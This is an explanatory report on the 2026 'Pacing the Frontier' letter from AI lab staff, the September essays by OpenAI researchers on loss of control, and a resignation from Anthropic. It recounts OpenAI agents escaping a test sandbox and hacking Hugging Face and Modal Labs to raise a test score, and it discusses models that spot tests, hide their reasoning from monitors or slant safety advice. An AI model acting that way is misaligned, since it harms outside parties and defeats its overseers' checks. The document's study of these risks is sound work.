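"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and it doesn't say under what conditions anyone should. It doesn't mention extinction, define "pace" or suggest who would set it, and it asks nothing of its signatories' employers.

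The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that much of this was deliberate. He points to the choices to ask for preparation instead of action, to use the word "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and to leave out how bad things could get. Each choice let more people sign. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today can still want the means to carry one out later, and someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks doesn't have to endorse a prediction that AI will kill everyone. The letter also attributes its opening claim about automated research to the companies, so someone who doubts the claim can still sign.

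In 2023 the heads of the three leading labs signed the statement on extinction, which contained no requests for the labs, but did not sign the call for a six-month pause. The 2026 signatories addressed their request to the government, so a company could endorse the letter without changing its plans.

The distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down was easy to miss. Gold reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately described a request for the ability to hit the brakes if necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across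 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). However, some signatories' own comments show that they do want a slowdown.

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatories late on 28 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August.

Unlike the "Right to Warn" letter, this one had signatures from people in charge of making models more capable. They included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, also signed, and Ilya Sutskever had signed by 2 August. Pachocki described his fears at greater length in an essay that September.

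Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in a comment that models do more of his team's work every month, including code optimization and the design and analysis of experiments. He said this had "significantly increased our rate of progress", and he was not sure where, or whether, it would level off. The comment appears in a plain-text copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* site made on 28 July. It supports the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research, which Joseph is well placed to see. He did not claim that people are losing control of the result, and his comment doesn't show that they are.

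Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the number of signatories on the evening of 28 July with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. The headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, a few of whom signed, so the shares don't measure what fraction of researchers signed. The DeepMind share is probably too high, because some of the 199 work in other parts of Google. The count also includes only first-day signatures. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed or may not have seen the letter. Still, over 90% of Anthropic's staff and an even larger majority at the other two companies had not signed, so the letter can't establish what a typical employee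 thinks. It is better evidence of what senior people think. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed, for example.

Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous. Many of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the letter and whose official account had endorsed it. They either signed before learning of this support or had reasons to stay anonymous despite it.

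Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Dario Amodei's name was missing at first but appeared later that day. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that he waited to avoid pressuring his staff, or that the organisers kept him out of it until publication. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had not signed when that post appeared.

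### The break-in at Hugging Face and the letter's timing

Earlier in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, apparently to score higher on the test. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the letter came out a week later. The letter contains no reference to the break-in, and the dates don't show whether the disclosure prompted it. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Bloomberg had already reported that employees were circulating the petition, but nobody has published the date of the first draft. A week is a short time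 for people at rival companies to agree on a text, so the drafting may well have begun before the disclosure.

The idea behind the letter is older. On 4 June, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work. Years earlier, *Coordinated Pausing* examined how developers could stop together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

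The break-in probably led more people to sign the letter. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that recent events showed alignment needed more resources than people had thought.

### How far the signatories disagree

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left comments, and they agreed on almost nothing except the request itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager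 at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than people while nobody knows how to control them.

Jeremy Hadfield, a colleague of hers at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he thought that if governments were going to try it anyway, they should plan it carefully instead of improvising in a crisis.

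They also disagree about what pacing would mean. Gao takes it to mean going slower. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down does not mean reducing the pace of research and development, and that she wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety. Lauren Deason of Meta asked for much more clarity about what the phrase means.

Others worried about who would control a slowdown. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive", and was not sure that automated research was the right thing to pace. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, by contrast, wanted binding regulation immediately.

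Everyone who signed therefore wants there to be a way to slow AI development, but the number who would use it could be much smaller. Counting Carroll and Achiam as supporters of the same policy would be a mistake.

But the comments show unease among people whose job is to speed up AI progress. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

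### Racing and slowing as a game

The signatories' case depends on a claim about incentives, which Axios compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are only two labs, and each must either race or slow down. The invented numbers below show how good each choice is for a lab, given what its rival does.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

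If the rival slows, the lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So the lab races whatever its rival does, and the rival, which has the same payoffs, races too. Each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

The 0 for slowing alone reflects a common view among the labs that a company that stops by itself gives up its position without making anyone safer. Astral Codex Ten estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its staff and investors' money would go elsewhere. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause.

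Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, because a lab gains little by finishing first with a system it can't control. Racing while the rival slows is now worth only 2, and the other numbers stay the same. The lab now does better by slowing if its rival slows (3 rather than 2), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do.

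Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow. On average, slowing pays 3p, and racing pays

2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Slowing is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above one half. A lab that sees a 40% chance of its rival slowing down will race, even though both labs would rather slow down together. If a way to check on the rival raises the lab's estimate to 80%, it will slow down without being forced.

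The letter may help a little here. A lab can't trust a rival if it believes the rival still values winning at 4. When the chief scientists of competing companies sign the same warning about losing control, each has some evidence that the others see the danger too. Schulman signed partly because he thought the letter would create "common knowledge", meaning that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, reads the letter similarly in comments that Astral Codex Ten reproduces.

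A lab could easily sign the letter and race anyway, so verification matters a great deal to the signatories' request. It matters even more with several competitors, because one lab that keeps racing can spoil a slowdown. If a lab is 90% sure that each rival will slow, and the rivals' decisions are independent, it can be about 59% sure that all of them will slow if it has five rivals, but only about 48% sure if it has seven.

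Verification by itself does nothing if racing alone is really worth 4 points, because a lab that knows its rival is slowing will overtake it. Somebody also has to punish racing. If the penalty is 2 points and inspectors catch a racing lab more than half the time, the expected loss is more than 1 point, enough to make slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. The letter's phrase "technical and governance tools" covers both detection and punishment, since inspectors need technical means to detect racing and governments need rules that let them punish it.

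In a real race, unlike this game, labs choose among many speeds, and they choose repeatedly, so they can punish one another for cheating. They also disagree about the numbers. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will put the value of winning close to 4, and will probably consider the whole effort a waste of time.

### What inspectors would have to measure

Hashim gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to ban training runs above a certain size until alignment tests had reached a certain standard. To check compliance, each country would have to know how much computing power the other's labs were using and for what purpose. He thinks such checks are technically possible and compares them with the inspections under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but expects them to be hard to design.

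A limit on the size of training runs would also miss much of what worries the signatories, because AI systems can look for better algorithms in many small experiments. An inspector would therefore want to measure how much of a lab's computing power is running automated researchers and their experiments, and how much is serving customers. Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion of limiting research to about 10% of computing power would depend on this measurement. It is hard to make because a model designing an experiment and a model answering a customer can run on the same chips in much the same way.

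Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wanted labs to disclose more about frontier training and about how they use their models internally. His colleague Brandon Houghton, also a signatory, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems out of sight, which would "slow access without slowing the frontier". He also wanted inspections to protect sensitive data. Mowshowitz mentions research that might help. It found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could then rerun a small sample of a lab's work and check that it matched the lab's account.

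The alignment tests may be the hardest part. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wanted any agreement to rest on rigorous measurements of risk, not arbitrary thresholds. But Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google, pointed out that people can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Inspectors know how to count computing power, though it is a crude guide to danger. Nobody yet has an equally dependable measure of whether a model is safe, so an agreement to wait until models pass a test could end too early or not at all.

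### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI expected that AI development might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" and linked the letter to its own research on self-improvement. Google issued a general statement about developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. On the same day, Zuckerberg presented wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

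Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter and that he had discussed pacing with the White House. In September, Amodei made a more detailed proposal in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

### Four objections and their replies

Some people doubted that the letter would achieve anything. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the US government would never hand important decisions about a military technology to an international body. He compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence despite having built them. In his view, employees' letters work when they pressure managers, as the letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI did. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials political cover to act.

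The comparison with OpenAI is a good one because its staff threatened to leave in 2023, whereas the 2026 signatories made no threats. But the signatories could not have got what they wanted from their managers alone. Stephanie Chan of Google and Penington both mentioned antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back. A government can permit such an agreement or require all the companies to slow down.

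Other critics suspected the labs of advertising how powerful their products are or inviting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Astral Codex Ten put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter at perhaps 30%. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, so the company was certainly involved to some extent, but that doesn't show it was in charge. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI shared part of the suspicion and called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed letting companies capture their regulators. The best reply is that OpenAI had paused some training after the break-in, as Altman revealed that week, and a company is unlikely to invent a danger that interrupts its own work. That answers the charge of advertising better than the charge about smaller rivals, because a badly designed pacing agreement could well protect the leading companies.

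The signatories named competition between countries as part of the problem and asked for an international effort. They did not propose that any country slow down alone. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers commonly fear a slowdown would hand the lead to China, which is a strong argument against slowing alone. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed but insisted that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. It is unclear whether China would agree, or whether anyone could tell if it cheated. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and regarded an arms race with China as the much greater threat.

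Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was too weak. He called it progress but accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and that nobody would open a bridge with either risk of collapse. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from the latest security breach to the end of humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

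Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better and that signatories ought to have been able to accept it, but thought many of them wouldn't have signed a letter that used the word "stop". He is probably right, given how many signatories expressed doubts even about "pace". But Soares identified a real problem, which is that a legislator who reads the letter can't tell whether OpenAI's chief scientist fears a bad year for computer security or human extinction.

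## OpenAI researchers who warn and stay (September 2026)

Three OpenAI researchers publicly voiced worries about AI in September 2026 and kept their jobs. On 6 September, about six weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier", chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in an essay on OpenAI's website. He worried that no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, asked in a post whether things were moving too fast. Dan Selsam, who works on ways to pretrain models with less data, argued that slowing down would not be enough.

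### What Pachocki fears and asks for

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) traces his concern to mid-2023, when an internal project convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetimes. He now strongly expects, "based on internal results", that progress could continue at its recent speed to the point where AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

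He mainly fears that people will lose control of systems they don't understand. He says AI is grown more than designed, because a lab repeats a simple optimization step on a vast amount of computing power and gets a system that nobody can fully describe. He wants AI to follow instructions, but he cares more about "value alignment", which means that a model keeps to good principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new, whether or not it believes people are supervising it.

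Neither of the main training methods guarantees this. Labs reward models for behavior that fits a written set of principles, but the rewards cover only situations that come up in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but violated other limits. Labs also try to draw out the well-behaved characters a model has absorbed from its pretraining data. Pachocki warns that enough further training on very hard tasks can teach such a model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal.

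Nobody has a good theory of how training carries over to new situations, so Pachocki thinks checking a model is arguably even more important than the training methods. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it acts, and OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this writing, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But the monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a report by The Information that a new technique in OpenAI's latest model may also have made its thoughts less transparent, which OpenAI disputes.

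Pachocki's account of monitoring is the strongest part of the essay. He is well placed to know, and his company gains nothing obvious from his admission that its main way of checking its models is weakening. His forecast about self-improvement is harder to judge because he did not publish the internal results.

He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that labs must meet before they can continue development. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He did not say how long that was, or what result should make OpenAI slow down. He sees one strong argument for speed, that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he doesn't think it excuses recklessness.

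Pachocki also co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion by Chan, Winter and colleagues, published on 28 September, as did Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They treat an explosion as a serious possibility, not a forecast. Two of the co-authors, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, also criticised current practice, saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", according to Gioino (2026) in *We can't trust them completely*. Rules that apply only when a lab releases a model would miss this problem, but Pachocki's standards could cover it because they would apply to development itself.

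### Selsam's argument

Selsam has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, almost five of them at OpenAI, where he helped pioneer the training of models' chains of thought. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he writes that he had expected language models to become limited, harmless technology, as earlier AI techniques had after seeming mysterious at first. He still thinks the models have serious weaknesses, since they need far more data than a person to become competent and learn only superficially after training. But he no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much.

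His argument has five steps:

1. Models may well improve dramatically again within a few years. AI research is largely a matter of raising a few scores, and raising them has usually made models more powerful. Models already speed up coding, though Selsam sees no clear trend yet in harder tasks such as interpreting ambiguous experiments.
2. Training gives models goals that nobody intended, and they often do extreme things to achieve them.
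3. A model that could overpower humanity would have many new and undesirable ways to achieve its goals.
4. So if a powerful model ever realizes that people can no longer restrain it, nobody should be confident that it will stay within the limits they set. Selsam's best guess is that it would industrialize the planet until people could not live there.
5. Tests won't give a reliable warning, because models increasingly recognize them and will behave well while they think people are watching.

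Selsam thinks pacing alone would fail because of the last step. A slowdown gives researchers more time to test a model, but if the model recognizes the tests, the results will be reassuring whether or not it is safe. He expects researchers to invent scores for alignment and watch them rise like every other benchmark, while the models produce eloquent arguments for trusting them with power. Pachocki would hold labs back until they are confident in their safety measures, but Selsam worries that they will become confident too easily.

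The two men also disagree about getting help from AI. Pachocki wants automated researchers to work on alignment, while Selsam fears that models may soon slant their advice about it, perhaps because of how they expect future models to be trained. Selsam reports that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive, and that they rely on models even to understand their own work, so they may not notice the slant.

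The second step is the easiest to dispute. Selsam's most striking evidence for it is the recent wave of attacks by groups of AI agents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents in the Hugging Face break-in "rogue". She argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy, when the agents were working on a task that OpenAI had set and using access that it had provided, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Selsam accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks. But he thinks that even someone who knew about every mistake would not have predicted how the agents behaved, and points out that some sacrificed themselves for the group.

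Khlaaf is right that pursuing a high score is not the same as having a secret goal. The break-in is better evidence that models will do extreme things to achieve goals people gave them than that they invent goals of their own. Selsam's argument can still hold, because a very powerful model could do great harm while carrying out a badly specified task.

### How much a passed test can tell

Selsam claims that we will learn "almost nothing new" from future experiments about how models would behave without human constraints.

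Suppose researchers start out thinking there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test. A dangerous model always passes if it recognizes the test, and passes 20% of the time if it doesn't. If it has a chance a of recognizing the test, its chance of passing is

q = a + 0.2(1 − a)

Once a model has passed, the chance that it is dangerous is q ÷ (1 + q).

| Chance of recognizing the test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
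|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 17% |
| 75% | 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the model always recognizes the test, the researchers learn nothing when it passes. If it recognizes the test 75% of the time, they learn only a little from one test, but they could run more. With ten different tests, each recognized independently, a dangerous model passes all ten only about 11% of the time, and the chance that a model that passes all ten is dangerous falls to about 10%. If the tests share a flaw that lets the model recognize them all, the other nine add no information.

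Selsam's conclusion therefore depends on dangerous models recognizing nearly every test and using that knowledge to hide. If they unpredictably miss even a quarter of the tests, researchers can still learn a good deal.

### What researchers have measured

In 2025 researchers from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. People scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so many of those tests were not well disguised. The models also suspected tests too often. These results show that models could recognize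 many tests when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted or change their behavior.

In a September 2025 study that did look at behavior, Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions such as lying, breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models mention more explicitly that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed such thoughts from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. So at least some of the good behavior depended on the model suspecting a test. This is the best experimental support for Selsam's view, though the researchers could not say how the trained models would behave in real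 use.

The problem has grown since then. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. In March 2026 OpenAI and Apollo reported that models also came to reason more about grading and oversight during training meant only to make them more capable. Apollo could not fully complete its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness made the results too hard to interpret, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

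The best comparison with real use is Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which studied six OpenAI models that came across warnings during long tasks. It compared the models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar situations in anonymized records of people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The opposite would be expected if models behaved better when observed.

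The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But what they thought the test was for seems to have made more difference. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of them. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, the results did not change significantly. Telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially.

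This is evidence against the claim that models behave better whenever they recognize a test. It isn't very reassuring, though, because the test still misrepresented how the models behave. A model that tries to please its examiner will look worse than it is if it guesses wrong about what the examiner wants, and may look better than it is if it guesses right. Later models will probably be better at guessing what a test is for. The test cases also only roughly matched the real ones, and the study covered ordinary programming work, where no model had a chance to escape human control.

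The measurements therefore support Selsam's claim that evaluation awareness is growing and can distort results. They don't show that models recognize nearly every test or generally use that knowledge to hide dangerous goals. But most of these figures are based on what models write in their reasoning, so they miss any model that recognizes a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

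### Other ways to check a model

The most direct reply to Selsam is to build tests that models can't recognize. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic systems. Passing such a test is more informative, but the realism is hard to maintain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers the same difficulty. Infobae reports that even in a simulation built from real conversations, a model may notice that a tool's made-up replies are inconsistent, and that a setting that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next.

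The deepest difficulty, which more realistic tests also can't remove, is that researchers can't safely give a model a real chance to take control. They can only make it believe that it has one, and more capable models should be better at telling the difference.

Watching models in real use avoids the problem of made-up settings. In July 2026 OpenAI described how limited, monitored use of a new model had revealed unwanted behavior that its tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model on those tests then made it behave more safely in real use. This is good evidence that developers can find and fix some problems as they appear, though learning from failures works only if people survive the first serious one. A model may also detect the monitoring, and monitored use can't show how the model would act with far more power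 than it has.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that an OpenAI-led study in March 2026 found 13 models mostly unable to reshape their reasoning on request. That was reassuring at the time, but six months later Pachocki was describing the decline of this way of monitoring models.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model rather than the text it writes. They might find signs that the model has detected a test even when it doesn't mention one, or that it has a plan its answer conceals. A model's internal calculations should be harder to fake than its words. But researchers have to know which patterns to look for. Pachocki compares the field today to neuroscience, in which people understand various small mechanisms but not the whole. He hopes to combine interpretability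 with the monitoring of written reasoning.

Outsiders could also examine how a lab trained the model. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It will check, among other claims, that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers. This check doesn't depend on fooling the finished model, so it is a promising response to Selsam. But it can't settle the matter, because he thinks models can pick up goals that merely coincided with reward in training, so the assessors may find no bad incentive and still not know what the model learned.

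None of these methods does what Selsam wants, which is to show how a model would behave if people could no longer stop it. Together, though, they could make it much harder for a dangerous model to pass as safe, because it would have to behave well in every setting, keep its plans out of its reasoning and leave no trace that researchers could find inside it. "Almost nothing new" therefore seems too strong, at least for now, but Selsam is right to warn against trusting alignment scores simply because they rise.

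### Why they stay

Pachocki's essay gives a reason to work at a frontier lab. He writes that OpenAI sought enormous computing power because its researchers believed that was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the impact of AGI. OpenAI now aims its research at self-improving AI for the same reason. As chief scientist, he can argue for a pause to the people who would decide on it, which he could not do if he resigned.

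Staying also gives a researcher access to evaluations and unreleased models. Pachocki could report that monitoring was getting weaker because he had seen the evaluations, and a former employee's knowledge of unreleased models soon goes out of date. The third common reason to stay is that a replacement might care less about safety. If Pachocki left over safety, OpenAI would appoint another chief scientist, possibly one less willing to call for slowdowns. Anthropic's founders made a similar argument about whole companies. Astral Codex Ten would also rather a large lab prepare for a coordinated slowdown, for example by developing ways to verify one, than stop alone.

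The obvious criticism of these researchers is that they are helping to build what they warn about. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that on the day Pachocki published his essay, OpenAI reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gave this lower priority because it considered self-improvement and automated alignment research urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, praised the warning but would have preferred the opposite choice.

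Pachocki's defense is that safety and capability have advanced together. For example, OpenAI could not have monitored chains of thought before it had models that reasoned in words. He also says that OpenAI's research direction does not mean he thinks greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. The company's official position that month was that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. These positions are consistent only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting too close to unsafe self-improvement and is then willing to stop. Its training pauses in 2026 suggest some willingness, though outsiders can't tell how much Pachocki influenced them.

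The criticism is harder for Selsam to answer. He thinks the most important way language models fall short of people is that they need huge amounts of data, and he suggests that intelligence could be defined as how efficiently a system turns experience into competence. He specializes in making pretraining more data-efficient, so by that definition, success in his job makes the models more intelligent. He also thinks sufficiently capable models would probably destroy humanity.

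The argument about replacements doesn't help him much either. If others could easily do his work, his staying barely affects the pace of progress, but it probably also gives him little influence. If he is hard to replace, his leaving might slow progress slightly. Pachocki has a better case for staying because his position gives him a say over what the whole lab does.

People can also overestimate how much they will influence a project by joining it. Saunders thinks many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good it can, would have joined the atomic bomb project as "naive but clever technologists". Someone who stays to have influence should at least be able to say what it has changed.

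In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he was not especially worried about human extinction but thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough. He joined what he called "a parade of former colleagues" who had found the current path unacceptable.

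## Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic (September 2026)

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, two days after Jakub Pachocki published his essay. Coxon was much more junior than Pachocki, who stayed at OpenAI. That evening, Coxon explained his resignation in a series of posts on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". By 10 September the posts had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

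### From OpenAI to a lab that seemed more careful

Coxon studied at Cambridge and then worked on pretraining for about three years, nearly all of that time at OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious. He left after four months, so he must have arrived around May. Anthropic had withdrawn its pause pledge in February, so he knew or could have known about the change when he joined, and it can't be the main reason he left.

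In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he also cited as reasons that models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He told WIRED that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak out, although he thought the problem was broader (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway. Coxon had left OpenAI for a lab that would take more care, which was in effect the solution Anthropic's founders proposed in 2021. He came away believing that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or the labs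 slow down together.

### What he had seen and what he predicted

Coxon's most quoted claim is that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press, but that he hears them "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He did not claim to have seen a test result or a plan showing that AI will kill everyone.

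Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had noticed some of that pressure in what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

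This is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that "neither company is acting responsibly". He could reasonably reply that racing to build something nobody knows how to control is irresponsible even if the lab follows all its safety procedures. But someone who read only the posts would probably assume he had watched Anthropic break its rules. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but he had not exposed any wrongdoing, and California's new whistleblower protections probably don't cover a complaint as general as his.

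In the rest of what he wrote, he warned that AI models will soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He based this on the progress "we have all witnessed" in each of these areas, which he said was not slowing. A pretraining researcher can judge how fast models are improving much better than most people can, but pretraining experience doesn't help much in judging whether a model that is good at hacking would go on to seize power.

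His predictions later became more specific. On 19 November, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said that self-improving AI could compress decades of AI research into months. If people don't understand the AI, he said, this could lead to "highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems by the end of 2027". He also accused Anthropic of planning to start recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. Outsiders should be able to judge the accusation fairly soon, if Anthropic is open about how it builds its models. The prediction will be harder to judge because he said only that the systems were "potentially" dangerous.

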